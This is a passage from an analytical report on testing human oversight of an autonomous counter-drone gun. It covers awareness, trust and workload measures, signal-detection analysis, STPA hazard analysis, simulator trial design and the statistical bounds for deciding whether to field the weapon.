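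ARI's main historical evidence is weaker than it appears. Citing Hawley, ARI puts the whole Tornado engagement, from detection to impact, at under 10 seconds. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that Patriot operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. If the inquiry is right, the crew already had far more time than ARI's 5-second minimum, so that rule would have changed nothing. Their training had given them little reason to use the extra time.

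Critics have a stronger case when they object to vague claims about oversight. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that "human in the loop" often makes an AI system sound safe without explaining what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. The paper is about AI decision systems in general, not weapons. It cites a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest where the AI was better than the people. This evidence counts against adding a token supervisor, but a supporter of autonomous weapons could also use it to argue for removing the supervisor.

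At the depot, the operator's supervision of each shot is nominal for the five unexamined drones, but the operator may still be supervising the gun as a whole. Suppose the first two objects the gun hits turn out to be inspection drones, and the operator needs 5 seconds to notice and press stop. By then the gun will have fired at a third object and will be engaging a fourth, but the operator can save the rest. This is real control, provided the screen shows what the gun has just hit, but it would be misleading to say that a person had reviewed every engagement.

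Times in the log could help distinguish operators who check each track from those who approve without checking properly. The Cipher Brief recommends treating an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign, but in a real attack a careful operator would also approve nearly everything, because nearly every flag would be right. A better sign is when an operator who normally needs 9 seconds per track approves eight within 27.5 seconds. At an average of 3.4 seconds per track, that operator has probably skipped the flight schedule or the picture.

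### Moving judgment earlier

If people can't judge each target during the attack, a commander could make some of the judgments beforehand. The American directive already confines each engagement to the time and area that the commander and operator intended. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, writing in The Blaze (2026), proposes going further and applying the weapons control statuses that air-defence crews already use:

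- "weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order;
- "weapons tight" allows it only at targets positively identified as hostile;
- "weapons free" allows it at anything not positively identified as friendly.

Thibeau would let commanders choose the looser statuses where targets are easy to tell apart, such as a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic. In a crowded city, they would have to use weapons hold, which he says requires a person to authorise each engagement. He argues that this makes responsibility clear, because a named commander chooses the status.

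In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) defend a similar idea with a broader theory. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes too much micromanagement once robots become more autonomous. Instead, they draw on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

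With an hour's warning, the depot's commander could ground the inspection drones, so that nobody would have to identify the most likely friendly aircraft in seconds. The commander could then allow veto control for 40 minutes, in one sector north of the fence, against small drones flying faster than 30 metres per second. The gun would need consent to fire at anything else. If five of the eight tracks clearly met those limits and the other three were doubtful, the operator could spend the 27.5 seconds on those three. If four were doubtful, one would still go unengaged.

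Short permissions reduce the chance that something unexpected happens while they are in force. Suppose an unannounced friendly aircraft enters the sector at random, about once every 20 hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 3% during a 40-minute permission and 45% during a 12-hour one. But a commander who wanted continuous cover would have to renew a 40-minute permission 36 times a day, and those renewals could become as automatic as an operator's approvals.

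Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. The gun can check the time with a clock and the area with coordinates. It usually depends on its classifier to enforce a limit on target type, so if a commander permits fire only at attack drones, the gun could still fire at a light aircraft that the classifier mistakes for one. Speed and size limits are safer because the radar can measure both directly, though an attacker who learns the minimum speed for a target can fly slower.

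Weapons control statuses have the same weakness. "Weapons tight" requires positive identification, which the software may get wrong. "Weapons hold" may not guarantee a human decision either, because it allows fire in self-defence, and that exception could nearly always apply to a gun shooting at drones that are attacking its own depot. An army that wanted a person to approve each shot would have to write that into the status.

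Commanders also can't list every exception in advance. An air ambulance might fly low across the sector to reach a casualty, or a neighbouring unit that never received the order might launch a fast drone. A soldier under "weapons free" who recognised the ambulance would probably hold fire, because soldiers know what their orders are for. Mission command depends on subordinates who can tell when an order no longer serves its purpose. For several of its principles, Hepworth and colleagues answer both "yes" and "no" to whether machines can meet them, depending on the context. The depot gun would apply the limits exactly as written, so someone who can see the ambulance and knows the limits still needs a quick way to suspend them.

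## How perception, reliance and workload are measured

The calculations so far use assumed figures that would have to be measured in practice, such as the 9 seconds an operator needs to judge a track and the 60% of wrong flags that operators override. Researchers have instruments for most of these effects, but some popular ones don't measure what their names suggest.

### Situation awareness

The best-tested way to find out what an operator knows is to interrupt an exercise with questions, as in Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screen and asks about all three levels of situation awareness. At the depot, the questions might be where the nearest tracks are, which of them lie on the inspection drones' route, and which will reach the fuel tanks first. The researcher then compares the answers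 with what was happening in the simulation.

Lucky guesses can inflate the scores. If 80% of operators correctly say that the gun is in veto control, and consent control is the only other option, probably only about 60% knew and the other 40% guessed, half of them correctly.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks the operator one question at a time without pausing the task, and records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. The operator can still see the screen and may put off a question until things are calmer. SPAM may therefore miss the busiest moments, such as when eight drones arrive, when a reviewer most wants to know what the operator understands.

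The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is even easier to use. Operators rate their own awareness after the exercise, so the rating doesn't interrupt them, but they can't account for anything they didn't notice.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, compares the three measures. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between two displays, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. All the review's evidence that SAGAT is valid comes from Endsley's own literature surveys, which is a reason for some caution, although those surveys cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

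SAGAT looks weaker on reliability. In one study of nursing students, its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate, was between 0.37 and 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. But a low alpha may not matter much here, because an operator who knows the gun's mode won't necessarily know where the inspection drone is.

Most studies found no significant correlation between SART ratings and the accuracy of answers to SAGAT questions. In one study, people who answered fewer questions correctly rated their awareness higher. SART seems mainly to measure confidence. This can be useful, since an operator who is confident but wrong has no reason to check again, but it can't show that a screen helps operators understand the situation.

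Asking questions may also change what operators do. SPAM made performance or workload worse in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found this with SAGAT. Still, an operator who has been asked about the inspection drones' route may keep checking it for the rest of the exercise, so researchers should vary the questions.

Awareness needs to be measured directly because it can't be reliably inferred from results. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator may stop a mistaken shot by luck, or understand the situation perfectly but run out of time to act.

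Eye tracking records where operators look throughout the exercise without interrupting them. However, operators can look at something without understanding it. Aboard the *Vincennes*, an eye tracker could have shown that the air-defence adviser did not check the altitude, but not why the coordinator misreported it.

The evidence for eye tracking is mixed. Ten studies in one of the reviews compared it with SAGAT or a variant, and four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Where people looked, and for how long, was more informative than how often they blinked or how wide their pupils were. Changing light, glasses and stress can all distort the recordings. At the depot, eye tracking would be most useful for diagnosing failures. If operators missed ten wrong labels, it could show how many they missed because they never looked at the camera picture and how many because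 they looked and misjudged it, two problems that need different remedies.

### Predictions as a test of mental models

A researcher can test an operator's mental model by asking what the gun will do next. Useful questions at the depot would include:

- The gun is in veto control, a track has just turned red, and you do nothing. What happens?
- You release the hold switch while an engagement is still in the queue. Does the gun fire?
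- An inspection drone with a dead transponder flies home in heavy snow. Will the gun label it hostile?
- Who has checked today's flight schedule?

The last question is about people rather than the gun, but being wrong about who is responsible can be as dangerous as being wrong about which mode the gun is in.

Scores on such a test can be misleadingly high if most of the answers are obvious. If the gun holds fire at nine of every ten pauses, an operator who always predicts that it will hold fire scores 90% without understanding how it behaves. The test needs many cases where the obvious answer is wrong, and the researcher should report the score on those separately.

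Testing operators in a calm classroom can also miss gaps in their knowledge. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director may not have known that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, or may have forgotten it under pressure. A written question about what happens when a launcher becomes ready in automatic mode might have revealed the first problem but not the second. To detect forgetting under pressure, a researcher would have to ask during a demanding exercise.

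Questionnaires about how predictable a system feels are easier to run than tests of operators' predictions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops one such questionnaire. But an operator may sincerely find a gun very predictable without ever having seen it work in snow. Even correct predictions don't guarantee good decisions, since an operator may foresee a mistaken shot and still fail to stop it.

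### Detecting machine errors

Researchers can measure whether operators catch the gun's mistakes by treating each flag as a small detection task. The signal is a wrong flag, and the operator detects it by overriding. Let $H$ be the share of wrong flags that operators override and $F$ the share of right flags that they override. Signal-detection theory turns these into two numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

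The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. With the rates from the earlier example, in which operators override 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones,

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.10) \approx 0.25 + 1.28 \approx 1.53$$

$$c \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 1.28) \approx 0.51$$

The sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well operators tell wrong flags from right ones. It is based on a model in which each flag leaves the operator with some amount of doubt. If wrong and right flags produced the same doubts, $d'$ would be 0, and the operator could do no better than override at random. A $d'$ of 1.53 means that the average doubt about a wrong flag is about one and a half standard deviations higher than about a right one.

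The criterion, $c$, describes how reluctant operators are to override. They override when their doubt passes a threshold, and $c$ is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between their average doubt about right flags and their average doubt about wrong ones. When $c$ is 0, operators are as likely to accept a wrong flag as to override a right one. A positive value, such as 0.51, means they need more doubt than at 0 before they override.

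Separating the two numbers makes it easier to judge training. Compare the suspicious crew from the earlier example with a crew that has learned which flags to doubt:

| | Wrong flags overridden | Right flags overridden | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Course that makes operators more suspicious | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Course on which flags to doubt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

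The share of wrong flags that operators catch rises by 20 percentage points after either course. But the first course mostly makes operators more willing to override flags, and barely improves their ability to tell correct flags from wrong ones. The two courses would score the same on a test that counted only caught mistakes.

The best criterion depends on how many flags are right. If $a$ is that share, and accepting a wrong flag does as much harm as overriding a right one, operators make the least harmful mix of mistakes when

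$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The ideal criterion for this crew is about −0.6 in the quiet month and 1.9 in the major attack. A crew with a fixed criterion of 0.51 is too reluctant to override in the quiet month and too willing to do so during the attack. If releasing an attacker is worse than shooting at a harmless object, both ideal values rise.

This method needs an exercise in which somebody knows what every object was. Its results are also unstable when there are few wrong flags. An operator who overrides all six wrong flags in a trial has an infinite $d'$, because $z(1)$ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of wrong flags, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%, but the result then depends partly on the correction.

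Under veto control, an operator who has fallen asleep overrides nothing, so the log looks the same as it would for an operator who is extremely reluctant to override. Testers should therefore record whether the operator examined each track. They also need a separate measure for hostile drones that the gun never flagged, since the operator had nothing to override.

Research on reliance is moving in this direction but has not settled on standard measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, started with 729 search results and found only 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people changed their answers. Their definition of appropriate reliance requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.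 $d'$ and $c$ capture these two requirements fairly well. However, the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices.

### Why stated trust cannot stand in for reliance

The Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI lists "warfighter trust" as a tenet (Mezzacappa, 2025), so defence testers have an official reason to measure it. The usual instrument is a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. The designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

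That average can hide the difference between mixed views and no opinion. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that trust and distrust behaved as two separate factors. Suppose one operator at the depot gives every statement, whether of trust or distrust, a 6, perhaps because the gun performs very well in clear weather but alarmingly in snow. Another has no opinion and gives every statement a 4. Their combined scores are 4.3 and 4.0, although only the first operator's answers give the researcher something to follow up.

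The Jian scale is reliable in the narrow sense that people answer its questions consistently. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.94 in two studies of 270 people each. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. But participants had only read short descriptions of imaginary situations, and the questions about intentions included "I would follow the system's recommendation". People who had just called a system dependable could be expected to say that they would follow it.

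*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between people's final trust scores and the researchers' measure of reliance. The 294 participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings, and could let a software helper with 90% or 60% accuracy do the sorting for them. In the last phase, they decided whether to hand over each group of four pictures, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points per mistake. The trust scores came from the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which has nine statements, four about whether the person understands the system and five about how well it performs.

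This evidence is weaker than it appears because the experiment measured reliance as the slope of a curve showing how a participant's choices changed as the penalty rose. Somebody who always used the helper and somebody who never did would both have a slope of zero. Trust scores didn't predict how people responded to higher stakes, but they may still have been related to how often people used the helper.

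*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI in earlier studies. Stated trust also did not explain why the West Point cadets changed their answers less often than the public did.

Even a perfect correlation would not be enough, because how much operators rely on a gun doesn't show whether they rely on it at the right times. If half of 100 flags are wrong, the crew in the earlier example accepts 45 right flags and 20 wrong ones, or 65% in total. A second crew that accepted 65% of flags at random could honestly report the same trust, but its $d'$ would be zero.

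A high trust score is therefore not necessarily a good result. *How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of too much trust. It is reasonable to ask further questions after such an answer, but whether the trust is excessive depends on the system.

Trust questionnaires can still help to explain behaviour. If operators override many correct flags, high distrust scores suggest they doubt the gun. Low scores suggest they may be misreading the screen. *Adjust for Trust* proposes linking reported trust to behaviour by comparing the trust people report after one decision with whether they accept the AI's advice on the next, when it disagrees with their own first answer. Testers also need to check that people answered seriously. In a pilot of a newer trust instrument for test engineers, Lee (2025), in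 *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, found evidence that some participants had copied and pasted their responses.

### Estimating trust by computer

Repeated questionnaires interrupt operators, so some researchers try to estimate trust from the machine's behavior. Williams and colleagues fitted their model of trust in search robots to participants' reports. Participants answered a 14-question trust scale before each session and then reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. If they went 45 seconds without reporting, the simulation paused until they did.

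The model learned to predict these reports, so at best it estimates what an operator would say about trust, and stated trust is a flawed guide to reliance. The model is also hard to tailor to individuals. Models fitted to a person's first session sometimes fitted the second badly because the person's responses had changed. Grouping similar people helped in some cases, but the smallest group had only about four participants.

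The model would also be difficult to use at the depot because it needs a running score of how well the machine is doing. That score is easy to calculate when robots are finding simulated survivors, but not when nobody knows what the gun has hit. An estimate like this could be a useful research tool in exercises, but it would be unwise to let it control how much information the gun shows its operator.

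### Workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings. An operator facing a mass attack might give 85 for mental demand, 90 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 40 for frustration, 10 for performance (where a low score means success) and 5 for physical demand. The average is 50, the same as for a job that is moderately demanding in every way, so reporting the six ratings separately is safer. When the ratings are collected also matters, because a single rating at the end of a shift combines hours of quiet with one frantic minute.

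A secondary task measures how much attention the operator has to spare. The depot's testers could send routine radio calls during an exercise and record how quickly the operator answers. Slow answers suggest the gun is taking up most of the operator's attention. But an operator who gives the radio priority will answer promptly and neglect the gun, so testers have to measure performance on both tasks. Williams and colleagues gave their participants simple subtractions alongside the search task, and enforced a gap of at least 10 seconds between answers to keep them from neglecting the robots.

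Physiological measures are continuous but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues include two kinds of brain monitoring in their toolkit for ship supervisors: EEG, which records electrical activity, and fNIRS, which uses light to track blood oxygen. Heart rate is easier to record. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes three studies of display design and heart rate, two of which found higher heart rates with displays that gave people better awareness. A faster pulse in the depot operator might therefore mean that the operator is overloaded or just paying close attention.

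Workload and awareness should be measured together because each affects how a reviewer interprets the other. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (2024), Endsley, Dixon and colleagues found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with unmanned vehicles. But low workload doesn't guarantee awareness, since an operator who has stopped checking the gun's labels will also report low workload.

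### Response times

Three response times matter most at the depot, and testers have to define when each clock starts and stops:

- *Time to acknowledge* runs from the alert to the first action that shows the operator has noticed it, such as selecting the track.
- *Time to verify* runs from the alert until the operator has checked the evidence and decided what the object is.
- *Time to stop an engagement* runs from the gun's warning that it will fire until a sensor confirms that the gun has stopped.

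For counter-drone systems, Doroftei and colleagues propose measuring time to acknowledge and time to verification separately, because an operator may acknowledge an alarm quickly just to silence it. They also propose assessing whether the screen gathers all the relevant evidence in one place. Their list omits the time taken to stop an engagement, which a review of a gun under veto control needs to measure.

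Averages can hide the delays that matter. Suppose the gun fires 8 seconds after its warning, and testers record ten attempts to stop a mistaken shot with each of two screens:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Times to stop, in seconds | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 12, 15 |
| Median | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Stopped before firing | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Screen B has the better median and almost the same mean, but two of its operators press stop too late and the gun fires on two friendly drones. If those two operators had never pressed stop, the log would contain only eight response times, none longer than 5 seconds, and screen B would look perfect. Testers should count every missing response as a failure and report the share of shots stopped before the deadline, along with the slowest times.

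Speed also means little without accuracy, because an operator who stops every engagement will be very fast but will let every attacker through. A more realistic problem is a screen that makes operators hurry. For example, a new layout might cut the time to verify a track from 9 seconds to 6, so that the operator can judge four tracks instead of three in the 27.5 seconds available. But if operators then override only 45% of wrong flags instead of 60%, while still overriding 10% of right ones, $d'$ falls from 1.53 to 1.16. If all the flags in a raid are wrong, the operator catches an average of 1.8 with either layout. With only two or three tracks, the operator would catch fewer with the faster layout.

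### Choosing measures for a review

No single instrument covers all these effects. A reasonable set for the depot gun would be:

| Effect | Primary measure | Supporting measure | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | SAGAT questions during unannounced pauses | Eye tracking | Questions may prompt operators to look at things they would have ignored |
| Mental model | Predictions of the gun's next action, including in unusual conditions | Confidence in each prediction | Operators may know the answer but forget it under pressure |
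| Detection of machine errors | $d'$ and $c$ from overrides of wrong and right flags | Record of the evidence the operator checked | Unstable when there are few wrong flags |
| Stated trust | Jian scale, with trust and distrust scored separately | TOAST | A poor guide to what operators do |
| Workload | NASA-TLX, with all six ratings reported | Secondary task | Ratings can hide short peaks |
| Speed | Share of mistaken engagements stopped before firing | Times to acknowledge, verify and stop, including the slowest | Misleading without accuracy |

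## How tests are designed and turned into a decision

Testers can apply these measures at any point in a weapon's life, but a confusing switch is cheapest to fix before anyone builds it. A sensible sequence of tests for the depot gun starts with analysis on paper and continues after the gun is in use.

| Stage | Input | Output | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and hazard analysis | Planned missions, crew, modes and commands | Dangerous actions, their possible causes and design requirements | Causes that no analyst thought of |
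| Prototype trials | A mock-up of the screen and a few soldiers | Misread symbols, confusing steps and a revised design | Rare mistakes, and those that appear only under pressure |
| Simulation with operators | Working software, trained crews and tracks of known identity | Error rates and response times for crew and gun together | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Field testing | The real gun, drones, weather and radio links | Performance in realistic conditions | Rare events, and those too dangerous to stage |
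| Monitoring after fielding | Logs, incident reports and identified wreckage | Changes in the gun's errors or the crew's behaviour | Mistakes that nobody discovers |

Task analysis lists what the operator has to do, in what order and with what information. It can reveal, for example, that the flight schedule hangs on a wall behind the operator, who can't read it while watching the screen.

Prototype trials are good at finding common problems. If one soldier in three misreads a symbol, a trial with five soldiers has an 87% chance of including at least one who does. If one in ten misreads it, the chance falls to 41%.

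Field tests reveal faults that more controlled tests miss. According to the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), this is because developmental testers often check only narrowly defined requirements, whether or not those matter in use. DOT&E also found that tougher threats and environments then expose failures that milder conditions had hidden. Its report for fiscal year 2020 supported collecting such data earlier but maintained that a dedicated operational test would still be necessary. However, field tests are small, and forty flights without a mistaken shot would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

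Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept the machine's advice. In the quiet month, the depot's operators accepted 54% of flags, so ten acceptances in a row would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. During a major attack, the same run would happen about 26% of the time. An alarm set off by ten straight acceptances would therefore be useful in the quiet month but would give too many false alarms during the attack.

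### Hazard analysis of one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous actions and tracing their causes. Traditional methods concentrate on parts that break. Nancy Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts when none has failed.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the method in four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

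At the depot, one loss would be the destruction of a friendly aircraft, and the hazard is that the gun fires at a track that isn't hostile. The control structure runs from the commander to the operator, then to the gun's software and the gun itself. Feedback returns through the sensors and the screen. The analysts then take each command in turn and ask when it would be dangerous. For the command "switch to veto control", they might write:

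| How the command can be unsafe | Example at the depot |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it | Eight attackers arrive while the gun is waiting for approvals |
| The operator gives it | A mislabelled inspection drone is in range, and the gun fires at it |
| The timing or order is wrong | The operator switches before marking out the corridor where the gun may not fire |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The gun is still in veto control when inspection flights resume after a raid |

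An operator might switch modes while a mislabelled inspection drone is in range because they falsely believe that the new mode will apply only to tracks that appear later. Or they might lack feedback because the screen doesn't list the tracks that the gun is about to engage. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) also has analysts look for delayed feedback, conflicting commands and poor communication with another controller. For instance, headquarters might order the switch without knowing that the inspection drone is late.

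Thomas (2020) illustrates this tracing with a pilot who raises the aircraft's nose at low airspeed. The pilot may believe that engine thrust is increasing, or that the automatic throttle will "wake up" and increase it. The cockpit gives too little feedback to tell whether the throttle will leave its hold mode. An investigator who stopped at "pilot error" would miss that designers could improve this feedback.

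The analysts turn each unsafe action into a requirement. In this case, the requirement might be that the operator must not switch to veto control while an unverified track is in range. The operator could still break a written rule, which is another reason to build a confirmation step into the switch. Testers would then run the same situation in the simulator.

Larwood and colleagues offer a complementary method for AI. They examine each exchange between person and machine and ask, among other things, whether the output is accurate for every subgroup of inputs and whether the machine accounts for uncertainty in its data. They then trace each fault back to its causes and forward to its effects. A later step can lessen a fault or make it worse. At the depot, a flickering label could do a lot of harm if every flicker restarted the firing countdown.

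Harel (2026) objects that STPA assumes people can identify most hazardous scenarios during design, which becomes harder as systems grow more complex. This is a valid concern for the depot gun, whose designers can't foresee every kind of object its classifier will mislabel. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that analysts can also use the method on systems already in service, so the depot's analysts could add scenarios as incident reports arrive. STPA also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe action will happen, which requires trials with people.

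### The two military standards

American programmes use two standards that bear on this work. MIL-STD-882 covers safety and MIL-STD-1472 covers the design of equipment for human use.

The current edition of the safety standard appears to be the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The Air Force still used it in an instruction dated May 1, 2026, although slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, show a working group was already preparing a successor in 2023. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, programmes must include hazards from AI and autonomous weapons in the safety process.

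Under MIL-STD-882, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, try to eliminate it, and reduce the risk if they can't. An official with the right authority must accept whatever risk remains. The standard ranks design changes first, above warnings, procedures and training. Engineers would therefore have to consider redesigning the dangerous switch to veto control before relying on instructions in the manual.

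MIL-STD-1472H (2020) gives design criteria for controls, displays, alarms, labels and workspaces. It can help the depot's designers protect the firing controls against accidental use and make an alarm loud enough to hear. An inspector can check many of these criteria without an operator present. But a gun could meet all of them and still have a crew that rarely questions a hostile label, so a compliant design should go on to trials with operators.

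### A simulator trial for the depot gun

The testers would recruit 20 soldiers from several units who match the depot's future crew in training and experience. The simulator would use recorded tracks whose identities the testers know.

Testing at realistic rates is difficult because operators rarely see a wrong flag. In the quiet month, the gun produces 49 wrong flags in 720 hours, or about one every 15 hours, so each operator would have to watch the screen for about 220 hours to see 15 of them. Testing with raids doesn't solve this. Only one flag in 20 is wrong during the major attack, so an operator would have to judge 300 flags to see 15 wrong ones.

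Testers can save time by inserting errors. Fifteen eight-minute scenarios, each with one mislabelled inspection drone, fit into a two-hour session. But the operator then sees wrong labels about 110 times as often as at the depot, and will probably start checking every flag after the third or fourth. In the experiments on rare targets and reliable automation, people missed more when there was less to find, which suggests that this crew would catch more mistakes in the simulator than at the depot.

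The trial should therefore have two parts, and every operator should do both. The dense session supplies enough errors to compare screens or training courses. The second part is an eight-hour night shift with about 11 tracks, roughly the quiet month's rate, and a single wrong label near the end. The testers shouldn't tell operators when the wrong label will appear or how many to expect. If operators stop 80% of mistaken shots in the dense session but only 55% at the end of the night shift, the 55% is the better guide to ordinary duty, though with 20 operators it is a rough estimate.

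The night shift tests fatigue, but the testers should also compare tired and rested crews on the same kind of scenario. Otherwise they won't know whether tiredness or the rarity of errors caused a difference in performance. They should also compare good and degraded communications, using some scenarios in which the radio to the inspection team fails, the schedule is an hour out of date, or the stop command takes two seconds longer to arrive. Combining the two comparisons gives four conditions, which leaves only 75 of 300 scenarios for each.

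To find out whether the crew and the gun work well together, the testers also have to test each one alone. They can replay the tracks and let the gun engage everything it flags. Then they can hide the gun's labels and have operators identify tracks from the radar and camera. Operators should get different but equally difficult tracks in each condition, so they can't remember the answers, and half should start without the labels.

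Here is how the quiet month's 1,000 tracks might turn out. The figures for the gun alone and the joint system follow from the earlier assumptions, but those for operators alone are invented.

| | Hostile drones missed, of 20 | Harmless objects engaged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun alone | 1 | 49 |
| Operators alone | 6 | 10 |
| Operators with the gun's labels | 3 | 20 |

If a missed attacker does as much harm as $k$ mistaken shots, the total harm is $k + 49$ for the gun alone, $6k + 10$ for the operators alone and $3k + 20$ for the joint system. The joint system is best when $k$ is between about 3.3 and 14.5. Below that range, the operators alone are best because giving them the labels increases total harm. Above it, the gun alone is best because adding the operators increases total harm. A commander has to choose $k$ before seeing the results, since a value chosen afterwards could make any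 of the three look best.

Even a good simulator leaves things out. The operators know that nobody will die, and the recorded tracks contain only the kinds of drone that someone has already encountered. Field tests can check some of these gaps by repeating a few scenarios with real aircraft and a gun that can't fire.

### How many trials are enough

The testers might want to show that operators almost never make the dangerous switch to veto control. Suppose that each of the 300 dense scenarios gives them an opportunity to make it, and nobody does. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a run this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

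$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

This calculation assumes that the 300 results are independent, which isn't true if 20 operators do 15 scenarios each. Someone who misunderstands the switch is likely to misuse it repeatedly, and someone who understands it will probably get all 15 right. If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials is

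$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1 + (15-1)\times 0.1} = 125$$

and the upper bound rises to about 2.4%.

Giving the same 20 people more scenarios would help only a little. The effective number could never exceed 20/0.1 = 200, so the bound would stay at about 1.5% or higher. Sixty operators doing five scenarios each would give a bound of 1.4% with the same 300 scenarios. Recruiting more soldiers is harder than keeping the first 20 for another day, but it improves the test much more.

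The testers also can't estimate the correlation from a trial with no failures, because every result is the same. They need earlier data, or they have to report the bound for several plausible correlations. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would reduce the effective sample size to about 58 and raise the bound to about 5%.

The bound from the night shift is weaker still, because the true failure rate could be as high as 14% even if all 20 operators stop the gun after their one wrong label. The dense session gives a more precise estimate, but for people who are more alert than they would be in normal conditions, which the night shift matches more closely. Reporting only the dense session's 2.4% would hide that difference.

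Trials like these can't establish very low risks. MIL-STD-882, for example, defines a "remote" mishap as one with a probability below 1 in 1,000 over the life of an item. Even showing that the failure rate per scenario is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and a gun will meet many such situations in its life. Engineers who need a risk that low can't rely on operators alone. They could, for instance, physically prevent the gun from firing into the inspection drones' corridor and test that mechanism separately.

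For common mistakes, testers try to estimate a rate rather than rule one out. If the gun fires after 40% of wrong labels, 300 independent trials would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and an effective sample of 125 would give about 9. Either sample is large enough to detect a large improvement in the screen but not a small one.

### Turning results into a decision

Officials should fix the thresholds before the trial, because afterwards they will know which threshold the gun needs to pass. They should also decide what a failure would lead to. A set of rules for the depot gun might look like this:

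| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Operators misuse the mode switch in more than one of 300 scenarios | Redesign the switch and repeat the scenarios |
| Operators stop enough mistaken shots by day but not in snow or at night | Allow veto control only by day in clear weather |
| Experienced operators pass but new ones don't | Lengthen the course and test a new group of recruits |
| Nobody fails, but the upper bound is above the limit | Run more trials with additional operators |
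| The joint system does more harm than operators alone, even after a redesign | Refuse to field the gun with its labels |

A strict threshold can also reject good weapons. If the maximum acceptable failure rate is 1% and officials allow no failures in 300 independent trials, a gun with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test that tolerates a few failures would be more likely to pass that gun, but it would cost more. A loose threshold can accept weapons that fail too often, so officials who can't afford a larger test have to choose which mistake they would rather risk.

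Narrowing the conditions of use is often the quickest remedy, although a limit to clear weather is harder to enforce than a limit to daytime. The AutoPractices Project recommends setting limits on use early in a system's life, which would also help test designers know which conditions to include.

If new recruits still fail after a longer course, the fault is probably in the screen, even though extra training is tempting because it requires no hardware changes. The retest must use people who haven't seen the scenarios, or it will partly measure their memory.

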